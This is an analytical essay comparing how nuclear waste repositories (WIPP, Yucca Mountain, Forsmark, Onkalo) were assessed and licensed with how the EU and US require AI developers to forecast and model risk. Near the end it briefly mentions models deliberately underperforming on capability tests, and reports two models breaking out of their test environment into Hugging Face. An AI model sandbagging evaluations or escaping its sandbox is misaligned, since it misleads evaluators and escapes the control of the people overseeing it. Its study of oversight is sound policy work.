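The 1982 Nuclear Waste Policy Act required DOE to nominate at least five sites, recommend three for detailed study, and then propose one. DOE chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada, Hanford in Washington State, and Deaf Smith County in Texas for study. In 1987 Congress decided that studying all three was too slow and expensive, and amended the act to order DOE to study only Yucca Mountain. Nevadans called the amendment the "Screw Nevada" bill.

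The 1982 law also let a state object to being selected, but Congress could overrule the objection. Nevada objected in 2002 after President George W. Bush recommended the site, and Congress overruled it the same year.

In the 2004 case, Nevada argued that Congress had violated the Constitution by making one state carry the whole country's burden. This had been Nevada's main grievance since 1987. The judges disagreed because the Constitution gives Congress power over federal land. They also declined to review how DOE and the president had chosen the site.

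Nevada won on the 10,000-year compliance period, which the Academy had advised against. Congress had told EPA to write a standard "based upon and consistent with" the Academy's findings. EPA argued that the choice was partly a matter of policy, as the Academy had acknowledged. The judges said that EPA could have started from the Academy's advice and adjusted it for policy reasons, but that it had "unabashedly rejected" the advice. EPA had to write a new standard or ask Congress for permission to depart from the Academy's findings.

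The judges did not decide whether 10,000 years is a sensible period. In 1987 another federal appeals court had accepted the same period in EPA's general standard for repositories, which still applies to WIPP. The Yucca Mountain case was different because Congress had tied that site's standard to the Academy's advice.

Nevada's other technical claims failed. For instance, it argued that people might farm much closer to the repository than EPA's hypothetical resident, who lives 18 kilometres to the south. EPA answered that groundwater is deeper near the mountain, and that irrigating from more than about 90 metres down would cost more than the water was worth. The judges found enough evidence for this, but the argument assumes that pumping costs and crop prices will stay roughly the same for thousands of years. The judges required only that EPA have a reasonable basis for its choice, which is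 much easier to show than that the assumption is likely to be true.

Nevada also argued that the law required the rock to be the main barrier, with the canisters as a backup. The judges found that Congress had required several barriers without ranking them. They let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stop setting a minimum standard for each major part of a repository and instead judge the whole system by its performance assessment. This made the assessment more important, and Nevada challenged it next.

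### The 229 objections

DOE applied for a licence in June 2008, and that December Nevada filed 229 formal objections, called contentions. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Nevada objects — 229 times* (2008) quotes the state's attorney general, Catherine Cortez Masto, calling it "a seminal day for us". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission judges' *Memorandum and Order (Identifying Participants and Admitted Contentions)* (2009) lists 201 of Nevada's objections about safety, 23 about environmental law and five others. More than 100 challenged the performance assessment.

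DOE wanted the judges to reject many of Nevada's objections because the state had not shown that the alleged errors would push doses over the limit. Nevada's experts said in sworn statements that only DOE could practically do the calculations. The objections concerned 19 broad parts of the model, and correcting one part could change the effect of correcting another. If each part is either left alone or corrected, there are 2¹⁹, or about 524,000, combinations to run. DOE replied that Nevada had the software and that DOE had held a tutorial on the model.

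The judges decided that Nevada did not have to rerun the model to get a hearing. For example, the Commission's rules required DOE to consider alternative models, so a well-supported claim that DOE had not considered them was enough. The judges also rejected DOE's argument that "reasonable expectation" was an easier standard to meet than the usual "reasonable assurance", because the Commission treated the two as virtually the same.

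The judges accepted 299 of 318 objections and admitted eight parties, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Atomic Safety & Licensing Board Admits Eight Parties, 299 Contentions* (2009). They accepted all but seven of Nevada's objections, the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported. The Commission later rejected two more, which questioned DOE's competence and integrity. Many objections were nearly identical, and the judges accepted them as deserving a hearing without deciding whether any of them was right.

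Representatives of the Timbisha Shoshone Tribe and a second Native American group could not join the case at first because they had not met the requirements of its online document database. The judges said they would admit both groups once they complied.

### How the licensing stopped

President Obama had opposed Yucca Mountain during his campaign, and Nevada's Harry Reid led the Senate majority. In 2010 DOE asked to withdraw its application. It said the site was no longer a workable option but did not say it was unsafe. The Commission's judges refused the request, but they later suspended the case on the Commission's instructions, as Power Magazine describes.

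Several parties sued to restart the review, including Washington and South Carolina, which held weapons-production waste awaiting a repository. *Court Finally Rules on Yucca Mountain's NRC License Review* (Ferguson, 2013) also lists Nye County, which contains Yucca Mountain. Nevada joined the case against them. The law gave the Commission three years to decide on the application, or four if it explained the delay. The Commission had missed the deadline and still had at least $11.1 million to spend on the review, according to midpage's *In Re*. In August 2013 the appeals court ordered the Commission to resume the review, and the majority wrote that the Commission was "simply flouting the law" (quoted in *Yucca Mountain Litigation Saga Update*, Epifani, McBride and Gutherz, 2013).

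The money paid for the staff to finish their safety report but not for a hearing on hundreds of objections. As a result, no judge weighed the staff's conclusion that the site met the safety requirements against Nevada's case that it did not.

Whether the community accepted Yucca Mountain depends on who counts as the community. Nye County had overseen the project for more than 15 years and had filed its own objections, but it wanted the review to continue. Goedhart, who lived in the county, wanted a stricter standard. The state government opposed the whole project.

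### Sweden: a veto and a dispute about copper

The Swedish builder, SKB, also began badly, when residents protested against test drilling in the 1980s. SKB's staff told British government advisers they had learned that "you can't just turn up with a digger", however good the rock is. The advisers' account appears in nuclear-news' *UK’s Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) visit to Sweden’s radioactive waste facilities* (2026).

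In the 1990s SKB began asking municipalities to volunteer. A Swedish municipality can veto a repository, and the government can override the veto only in narrow circumstances. Voters in two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, rejected further studies in referendums, and SKB left. It eventually compared two municipalities that already had nuclear plants, Östhammar and Oskarshamn, and in 2009 chose Forsmark, in Östhammar. The industry agreed to support development in both municipalities and promised about three quarters of the money to the one not chosen, which made it harder to portray the payments as a bribe for taking the waste.

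The main scientific dispute was about the copper canisters. SKB expected copper to last because the groundwater at that depth contains almost no oxygen. In 1986, and again in 2007, researchers in Stockholm reported that copper had corroded in oxygen-free water and given off hydrogen:

2Cu + H₂O → Cu₂O + H₂

According to standard chemistry, this reaction stops once a tiny amount of hydrogen has built up. The researchers measured much more hydrogen than that. If they were right, the canisters might fail far sooner than SKB had calculated. Other laboratories, some paid by SKB, tried to repeat the experiments and mostly found no sign of continuing corrosion.

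In January 2018 the Land and Environment Court and the radiation safety authority, SSM, sent the government their opinions on the same day. SSM recommended approval. The court was satisfied with much of the application, including the site, but had doubts about the canisters. It listed corrosion in oxygen-free water, two kinds of damage from sulphide in the groundwater, hydrogen making the copper brittle, and the effect of radiation on these processes. It advised the government to approve the repository only if SKB could show that it would be safe in the long term despite these uncertainties.

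The court and SSM had much the same evidence but applied different laws. The court asked whether SKB had already shown that the repository would be safe, as the Environmental Code required. SSM applied the nuclear law and asked whether SKB was likely to meet the requirements, with more checks to come before construction and operation. They therefore disagreed partly about when SKB had to prove the repository safe. SSM also had more corrosion specialists, while the court had heard SKB's critics argue in person for several weeks.

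SKB submitted more research in 2019, and SSM kept to its recommendation. Östhammar's council voted 38 to 7 in favour in October 2020, and the government approved the project in January 2022. That decision bound the court on whether the repository was acceptable, so the environmental permit the court issued in 2024 mainly set conditions. The permit is now final, but this does not show that the court's doubts about copper were wrong. Research continues, and in June 2026 the government approved the next stage of the industry's programme, according to Regeringskansliet's *Regeringen godkänner fortsatt program för slutförvar* (2026).

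### Finland: one early vote

Finnish law gives the host municipality an absolute veto, but only at the beginning of the process. The council of Eurajoki, the municipality that includes Olkiluoto, voted 20 to 7 in favour of the repository in January 2000, and Parliament ratified the government's decision the next year by 159 to 3. Eurajoki already had two reactors, which provided jobs and a large share of its tax income. Its council had opposed a repository only a few years before the vote, but it changed its position during the 1990s and negotiated benefits with the industry.

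The early vote gave Posiva the confidence to spend two decades and a lot of money on one site. But the council agreed before anyone had dug a tunnel there, and 15 years before STUK reviewed the full construction application. If the tunnels had revealed something worrying, STUK or the government could have stopped the project, but Eurajoki could not have used its veto again. Östhammar voted much later, after it had read the opinions of SSM and the court. Its consent was better informed, though by then the municipality had been working with SKB for 25 years.

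### What surveys and interviews show about trust

Opinion polls fit these outcomes. In a survey before the vote, about 60% of Eurajoki residents accepted a repository, and in SKB's polls roughly four in five people in Östhammar were in favour. In Nevada polls, about three quarters of people were usually opposed. In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste* (1991), the psychologist Paul Slovic and two colleagues asked people what came to mind when they thought of an underground waste repository. Most answers were about danger, death or pollution, and very few were positive. The researchers blamed much of the opposition on distrust of DOE, which had hidden accidents and contamination at its weapons plants.

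SKB in Sweden and the state government in Nevada, both interested parties, paid for many of these surveys. The polls also can't establish causation. Trust may have helped the Nordic projects succeed, but a long period without accidents or broken promises also builds trust.

The anthropologist Vincent Ialenti studied trust inside a repository project, interviewing and observing Finnish safety assessors in the early 2010s for *Deep Time Reckoning* (2020). They were often modest about their models. Each specialist understood one part of the safety case well and had to trust colleagues for the rest. A forceful senior expert, whom Ialenti calls Seppo, had died years before, but some assessors still asked themselves what he would have thought.

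This is good evidence that even insiders accept much of an assessment on trust, but weaker evidence of why residents accepted the repository, since Ialenti mainly studied experts. It also suggests a weakness in highly trusted programmes. If few outsiders challenge the work, its quality depends heavily on colleagues willing to be as difficult as Seppo.

### Do assessments hide value judgments?

Shrader-Frechette, who also helped write the criticism of model validation described earlier, made the best-known philosophical case against Yucca Mountain in *Burying Uncertainty* (1993). Evidence about the next 10,000 years will always have gaps, so assessors have to decide whether what they have is good enough. They might reject a safe site, in which case the industry and taxpayers lose money, or accept an unsafe one, in which case people in the future get cancer. Choosing which mistake to guard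 against is an ethical decision, but a report that just calls a site "suitable" makes it look like a scientific finding.

She thought assessors at Yucca Mountain had often made this choice in the industry's favour, for example by treating a lack of evidence for a problem as evidence that there was none. Because future people cannot consent to the risk, she proposed keeping the waste in monitored storage for about a century so that later generations could decide. But those generations would then have to guard the waste and pay for its disposal, also without having consented, and their societies might be poorer or less stable than ours.

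One reply is that regulators can write the value judgments into public rules, where anyone can see and challenge them. The Academy's committee had advised this for human intrusion. Shrader-Frechette's book predates EPA's rules for Yucca Mountain, so it could not cover them.

The court cases give the reply some support, because in both a state found a questionable assumption and it was rejected. EPA had stated its reasons for the 10,000-year limit, including those based on policy, and Nevada used them to get the limit overturned. New Mexico publicly challenged the credit DOE wanted for markers, and DOE never received it.

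Other cases fit her criticism better. Nevada could see that EPA had assumed present-day farming costs, but could not persuade the court to consider more than whether the assumption was reasonable. Once such an assumption is in a rule, opponents usually can't challenge it in a licensing hearing, because the Commission's judges have to apply the rule. The judgments built into DOE's model were harder to find than those in the rules. Nevada needed lawyers and paid experts to turn them into more than 100 objections, and no judge ruled on the objections.

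EPA had been fairly open that its limit was partly a policy choice, and it lost the 2004 case because Congress had told it to follow scientific advice. A law like this gives an agency a reason to present its next policy choice as science, which is what Shrader-Frechette worried about.

Sweden did better at separating advice on the evidence and the law from the decision about whether the remaining uncertainty was acceptable. The court and SSM gave the advice, and elected ministers then made the decision. Voters knew who was responsible, but people harmed by a failed canister in 50,000 years will not be able to hold those ministers accountable.

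### Did assessments or procedures decide which projects went ahead?

| Repository | Safety review | Local power to refuse | Local and regional views | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIPP | EPA approved | None | Carlsbad in favour, state often opposed | Operating |
| Yucca Mountain | Commission staff favourable, no final ruling | State objection, which Congress overruled | Nye County wanted the review, state opposed | Halted |
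| Forsmark | SSM favourable, court had doubts | Municipal veto, with exceptions | Östhammar in favour | Under construction |
| Onkalo | STUK favourable | Municipal veto, early only | Eurajoki in favour | Licensed |

The quality of the assessment does not explain why Yucca Mountain stopped. DOE tried to withdraw its licence application in 2010, four years before NRC staff published their favourable findings on long-term safety. Forsmark went ahead despite a court's doubts about its canisters. But none of the four projects failed its regulator's technical review, so they cannot show what happens to a popular project with a bad assessment. SSM and STUK could each have rejected a repository, and local support might not have saved it.

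Procedure and consent fit the results better, though WIPP opened over New Mexico's objections and local communities had no veto. A veto can also stop a project that its nearest neighbours want. In 2013 two district councils in Cumbria, England, voted to continue looking for a repository site, but the county council voted no and ended the search.

Four projects are too few to separate these causes. One of the two without a municipal veto was halted, and both with a veto went ahead. If vetoes made no difference and one of the four was bound to stop, the chance of it being one without a veto would still be 50%. The countries also differ in many other ways. Östhammar and Eurajoki already depended on nuclear plants, whereas Nevada has no power reactors and was asked to take waste from the whole country. Finland and Sweden are neighbours with similar politics and almost the same repository design,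 so they hardly count as two independent cases.

The Trump administration's search for a state willing to take nuclear waste may soon provide a better comparison. The United States has more than 95,000 tonnes of waste to deal with (Patteson, 2026, *Five states selected as candidates for nuclear waste storage*). Cortez Masto, now a senator, is co-sponsoring a bill to rule out Yucca Mountain permanently. *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal* (Portuondo, 2026) notes that the bill fits the administration's plan. If a state agrees and a repository opens there, consent will have worked in the same country and under the same department where compulsion failed.

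## AI forecasts in law and in developers' safety decisions

The EU doesn't require developers to get anything like WIPP's certification before they release an AI model. But developers that sign the EU's code of practice must write risk scenarios, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and forecast when their own models will become more dangerous. California and New York have passed laws that require less. None of these rules sets a limit on the probability of harm like the one EPA set for WIPP.

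### What the EU asks developers to forecast

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale harms to health, security or society. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) lists 29 signatories, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

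Every signatory must consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over a model, large cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, the signatory defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It then estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and use surveys or joint forecasts with other developers, but it has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

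These are AI timelines, though much narrower than those in surveys of researchers. A company forecasts when its own products will reach a level it has defined, and it knows its plans for them. Many of the forecasts should resolve within a few years, so the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules, could score them. Under the code, developers setting a safety margin are supposed to consider how accurate similar assessments have been, but the code doesn't require anyone to publish a score. The AI Office gets the full document, while the public may get only a summary.

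The code leaves most of the method open. Developers must use "state of the art" ways of modelling risk, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a workshop report by Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), finds no consensus on what those are. An estimate can be a probability distribution or a single word such as "moderate". Two developers could therefore both comply with the code even if their estimates can't be compared.

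A developer may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable, using criteria it has written and justified itself. It must also state in advance what would make that judgment invalid.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order changes, impose fines and have a model taken off the market (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (*Overview of the Code of Practice*). It is too early to know whether the office would reject a weak scenario or an implausible date.

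### American laws and company frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which Jackson and colleagues describe as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, requires similar safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents. It was due to take effect at the start of 2027.

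Neither law requires developers to predict when a dangerous capability will arrive. California's law specifies how large a harm counts as catastrophic but sets no limit on its probability. EPA specified both for WIPP. Without such a limit, a regulator can check that a developer has assessed the risk but has no number to compare the result with.

Developers' own frameworks have a related gap. They set thresholds for what a model can do, not for the harm likely to follow, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. OpenAI's framework of April 2025, for example, required safeguards once a model reached "High" capability. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 did require some forecasting, by asking staff to predict informally whether test results would improve before the next full round of testing.

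The difference between capability and harm matters because a model that writes good malware causes little damage if few criminals use it or most targets are well defended. Repository assessors make the same distinction when they measure how easily plutonium dissolves and then calculate how much would reach people.

### Nuclear methods for AI

Several groups have tried to fill this gap with methods from nuclear power and aerospace. The method in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts with a structured list of a system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world, much as repository assessors start with a catalogue. Assessors using the method trace how each item on the list could lead to harm, and also work backwards from possible harms. They record their assumptions and assign each risk a likelihood band and a severity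 band.

The probability bands are wide, often spanning a factor of ten, because there is too little data for exact probabilities. Wide bands avoid false precision, but they can't show whether a probability close to a threshold is above or below it. At Yucca Mountain, for example, the volcanologists' combined estimate was only 1.5 times the screening threshold.

Wisakanto and colleagues also explain why the nuclear method doesn't transfer directly to AI. The method involves dividing a power plant into parts such as pumps and valves, measuring how often each fails, and combining the rates. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and an AI system may fail in ways its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing AI to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

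Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. All five fields combine guarantees against certain unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks. AI developers can offer few such guarantees, because they train their models rather than design the inner workings. Touzet and colleagues therefore want more research on AI whose safety can be proved.

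Some developers use safety cases instead. An AI safety case might argue that a model is safe to release because it can't carry out a serious cyberattack, and support this with test results. Touzet and colleagues think such arguments are useful but don't replace a risk model, because they don't try to cover all the ways harm could occur or estimate how likely each one is. Many AI safety cases lack an equivalent of a repository's performance assessment.

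Adding probabilities to a safety case is difficult too. If an argument needs ten independent claims to be true and each is 95% certain, the conclusion is only about 60% certain. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, a developer would have to be about 99.5% sure of each claim.

### From a scenario to a risk figure

Murray and colleagues set out the most detailed of these methods and tested it on cyberattacks. It has six steps:

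1. Choose the scenarios. The modellers combined types of attacker, target and attack, which gave 560 possibilities. They removed implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded military targets, and chose a few to represent the rest.
2. Divide each scenario into factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that each step succeeds, and the damage.
3. Estimate every factor for a world without AI, using past incidents and statistics.
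4. Choose a benchmark, or standard AI test, that is relevant to each factor.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if an AI model could solve progressively harder tasks from that benchmark.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation.

In the fifth step, an expert might estimate how likely a criminal group would be to produce a certain kind of malware with an AI model that could solve one particular task but nothing harder. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers and then revise them. For each factor they give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range.

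The modellers fit a curve to each answer. For damage, which has no natural maximum, the curve runs from *a* to *b*, peaks at *m*, and has the mean

(*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

If *a*, *m* and *b* are $1 million, $4 million and $13 million, the mean is $5 million.

The table applies the method to an invented case in which criminals lock hospitals' files and demand a ransom. For simplicity, it uses one value for each factor.

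| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group per year | 4 | 6 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Chance of then avoiding detection | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Chance of then locking the files | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Damage per successful attack | $5 million | $5 million |
| Expected damage per year | $60 million | $216 million |

AI raises the total 3.6-fold because the increases in individual factors multiply, even though no single factor rises by more than half. Testing one capability at a time could miss the combined increase.

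The real calculation repeats the multiplication many times with different values. Each time, it picks one expert at random and draws all the values from that expert's answers, so that it doesn't mix one person's optimism about defences with another's pessimism about attackers. This gives every expert equal weight, as in the volcanic study. A modeller can use the resulting distribution to say, for example, that yearly damage has a 90% chance of exceeding a certain amount.

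### Weaknesses of the method

Murray and colleagues admit that they chose mostly familiar kinds of attack, so the method could miss an AI agent that attacks a new kind of target in a new way. For simplicity, they also assumed zero chance of success by any route they hadn't listed. Repository catalogues can also omit possibilities, but WIPP's scenario classes at least cover every combination of the listed events, while the cyber scenarios are only a sample.

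Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants therefore thought many current methods give something like a lower bound on the total risk. If the risk from the sampled scenarios exceeds a limit, the total does too, provided the estimates are right, but the total may exceed the limit even when the sampled risk doesn't. This makes these methods better at showing that a model is too dangerous than at showing that it is safe enough to release.

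The method also leaves out some links between factors. For example, more criminals will probably try an attack if it is more likely to work. Suppose there is an even chance of 50 attackers who each succeed 6% of the time or 150 who each succeed 18% of the time. The expected number of successes is (3 + 27)/2, or 15. Multiplying the average number of attackers by the average success rate gives only 12. Modelling every link would take much more work, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of factors, from ten pairs for five factors to 45 for ten.

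A larger error could come from the tests. If testers fail to bring out everything a model can do, or the model deliberately performs badly, every estimate that depends on those tests will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this uncertainty would outweigh all the others if it were included. Repository assessors don't face the problem of deliberate underperformance.

The method is also slow. One risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, and few people understand both AI and the relevant danger. Murray and colleagues therefore had a language model play five cybersecurity experts. Its estimates from two similar benchmarks differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points, and its answers closely followed those of one of two human groups. These results show consistency but don't establish accuracy. Jackson and colleagues also warn of circularity, because the model is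 estimating the danger of the same kind of system as itself.

To check their reviewing process, the modellers secretly changed three of 12 probabilities before sending them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one expert in one field. The modellers hope to run better checks by predicting the results of experiments in which people attempt cyber tasks with and without AI, and by comparing their forecasts with trends in real attacks. These checks would test parts of the model within a year or two. Forecasts of loss of control would be much harder to test, because there are no past cases and no baseline risk without AI.

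### Who writes the assessment and who checks it

For both repositories and AI models, the party that wants to go ahead writes the first assessment. This is practical because that party has the data and the staff, but it also has the strongest reason to reach a favourable answer.

| | WIPP | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the assessment | DOE | The developer |
| Who checks it | EPA, before any waste arrived | The AI Office, which need not approve it before release |
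| What counts as acceptable | EPA's release limits | The developer's own criteria |
| How outsiders can object | Public comment, and in court except on recertification | Complaints to the AI Office |
| When it expires | New application every five years | Update at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions, or when the reasoning fails |

DOE waited about 18 months for EPA's decision, whereas an AI developer only has to give the AI Office its report by the time it releases the model, and can sometimes send the full version up to 15 working days later. The AI Office can still order changes or a withdrawal, but by then people may already depend on the model.

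The code also requires developers to have outside evaluators test their models, but *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, lists two exemptions. A developer is exempt if it shows that its model is about as safe as one that already complies, or that it could not find a qualified evaluator. Under the code itself, a model can serve as the safe comparison if it was on the market before the code came out, the developer knows enough about it, and the developer has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. Some comparisons may therefore rest on a model that nobody has fully assessed.

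Outsiders have less information than Nevada or New Mexico did. According to 高, anyone can report a suspected breach to the AI Office, and separate channels exist for whistleblowers and for companies that build on a model. But Nevada could write 229 objections because it could read DOE's application, and someone who sees only a summary can't easily challenge the assumptions behind it.

Some of the secrecy is justified, because a detailed scenario for a cyberattack could help an attacker. Publishing a model of copper corrosion carries no such risk. Participants in the workshop suggested publishing the general findings and giving the sensitive details only to trusted technical bodies. This would protect the public from misuse, but the public would have to rely on those bodies to scrutinize the details.

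### Who can say that a forecast is good enough?

Developers know the most about their models, but they earn money by releasing them, and this could bias their forecasts in either direction. A company might forecast a late date for a dangerous capability to put off expensive security, or an early date for an impressive one to attract investors. Regulators could compare the dates a company gives them with those it gives its shareholders.

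The code is meant to limit this conflict within each company. One way to meet its requirements is to assign risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or products. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the Commission's digital policy department, explains how to divide these duties. Separating them makes it easier to object to a release, but both executives still work for a company that benefits from it.

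Touzet and colleagues suggest a division of work closer to that in repository licensing. Developers would model the risk, independent experts would audit the work, and regulators would compare the result with limits fixed in advance. Policymakers would set the limits, because how much risk to tolerate is a question of values. Workshop participants added that no organisation should both advise a developer on a risk model and later audit it.

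The public had some say in writing the EU's rules. According to the European Commission, about 1,000 stakeholders took part in the drafting process, including government representatives and observers. But they did not settle what risk is acceptable, because the code lets each developer decide that. Consent is also harder to obtain than it was in Sweden or Finland, where the repository's host municipality could vote, because a widely used AI model can affect people almost everywhere.

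Recent incidents have strengthened calls for independent oversight. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

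Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety, and 20 other countries have endorsed the idea. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that the EU supports it but the United States opposes international regulation. The workshop considered a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which compares many independent models. Such a body could show where forecasts agree, but governments and companies would have strong reasons to press it for cautious wording.

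How good a forecast needs to be also depends on the decision. A rough estimate that a model might help criminals next year is enough reason to start work on safeguards, since little is lost if it proves wrong. An estimate that rough would be poor grounds for releasing the model, because a mistake would mostly harm people outside the company.

### Can a slow method keep up with AI?

The best argument against copying repository licensing is that it would take too long. Onkalo took 14 years to get from its construction application to its operating licence. Even EPA's 18-month review of WIPP would be too slow for AI. If METR is right that AI's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow 32-fold over those 18 months. A developer might withdraw a model before a reviewer could finish studying it carefully.

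Repository assessors also had a single site, where DOE has studied the same salt for decades and each recertification builds on the last. AI developers keep replacing their models, and even an existing model can become more dangerous when someone gives it new tools. The AI Office has to follow many companies, whereas EPA had only one repository to understand, and critics already say that enforcement is too slow and has too few resources.

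One reply is that much of the work doesn't need repeating, because attackers and hospitals don't change completely each time a company releases a model. Murray and colleagues ask experts about levels of ability rather than particular products, so a new model's test scores should immediately give a new risk estimate. This works only until a model solves every task on the test. Its score then no longer shows how much more it can do, and the experts have to start again with a harder test.

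Developers can also agree in advance on events that require a new assessment. Suppose a company argues that its model is safe because it can't complete a simulated attack on a hospital network. The company could commit to reassessing the model if any version completes the attack, if someone steals the model, or if criminals use a similar model successfully. The code already calls for such conditions. If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its safety argument, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

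Workshop participants generally preferred such triggers to a fixed schedule alone. WIPP's experience supports this preference, because the gap between applications grew to more than seven years while drilling increased rapidly. But a trigger works only if someone has anticipated the event and notices when it happens. A fixed date also prompts reviewers to look for changes nobody expected, so the code sensibly uses both.

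The timeline forecasts have a looser review schedule than the reports on individual models. A developer must review its whole framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works. At the growth rate METR currently measures, the time horizon would increase about tenfold in a year, so a date that looked reasonable at one annual review could be badly wrong well before the next. Developers could avoid this by updating the date whenever a new model scores much higher than they had forecast.

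Even with triggers, the developer decides when its own safety argument has failed. The code requires an update when the developer has "reasonable grounds to believe" this, and then allows a "reasonable amount of time" to make it. A company about to release a profitable model may be slow to find those grounds. Outside evaluators could run the agreed tests and report the results directly to the AI Office. This would take days or weeks, while a full licensing review takes years.
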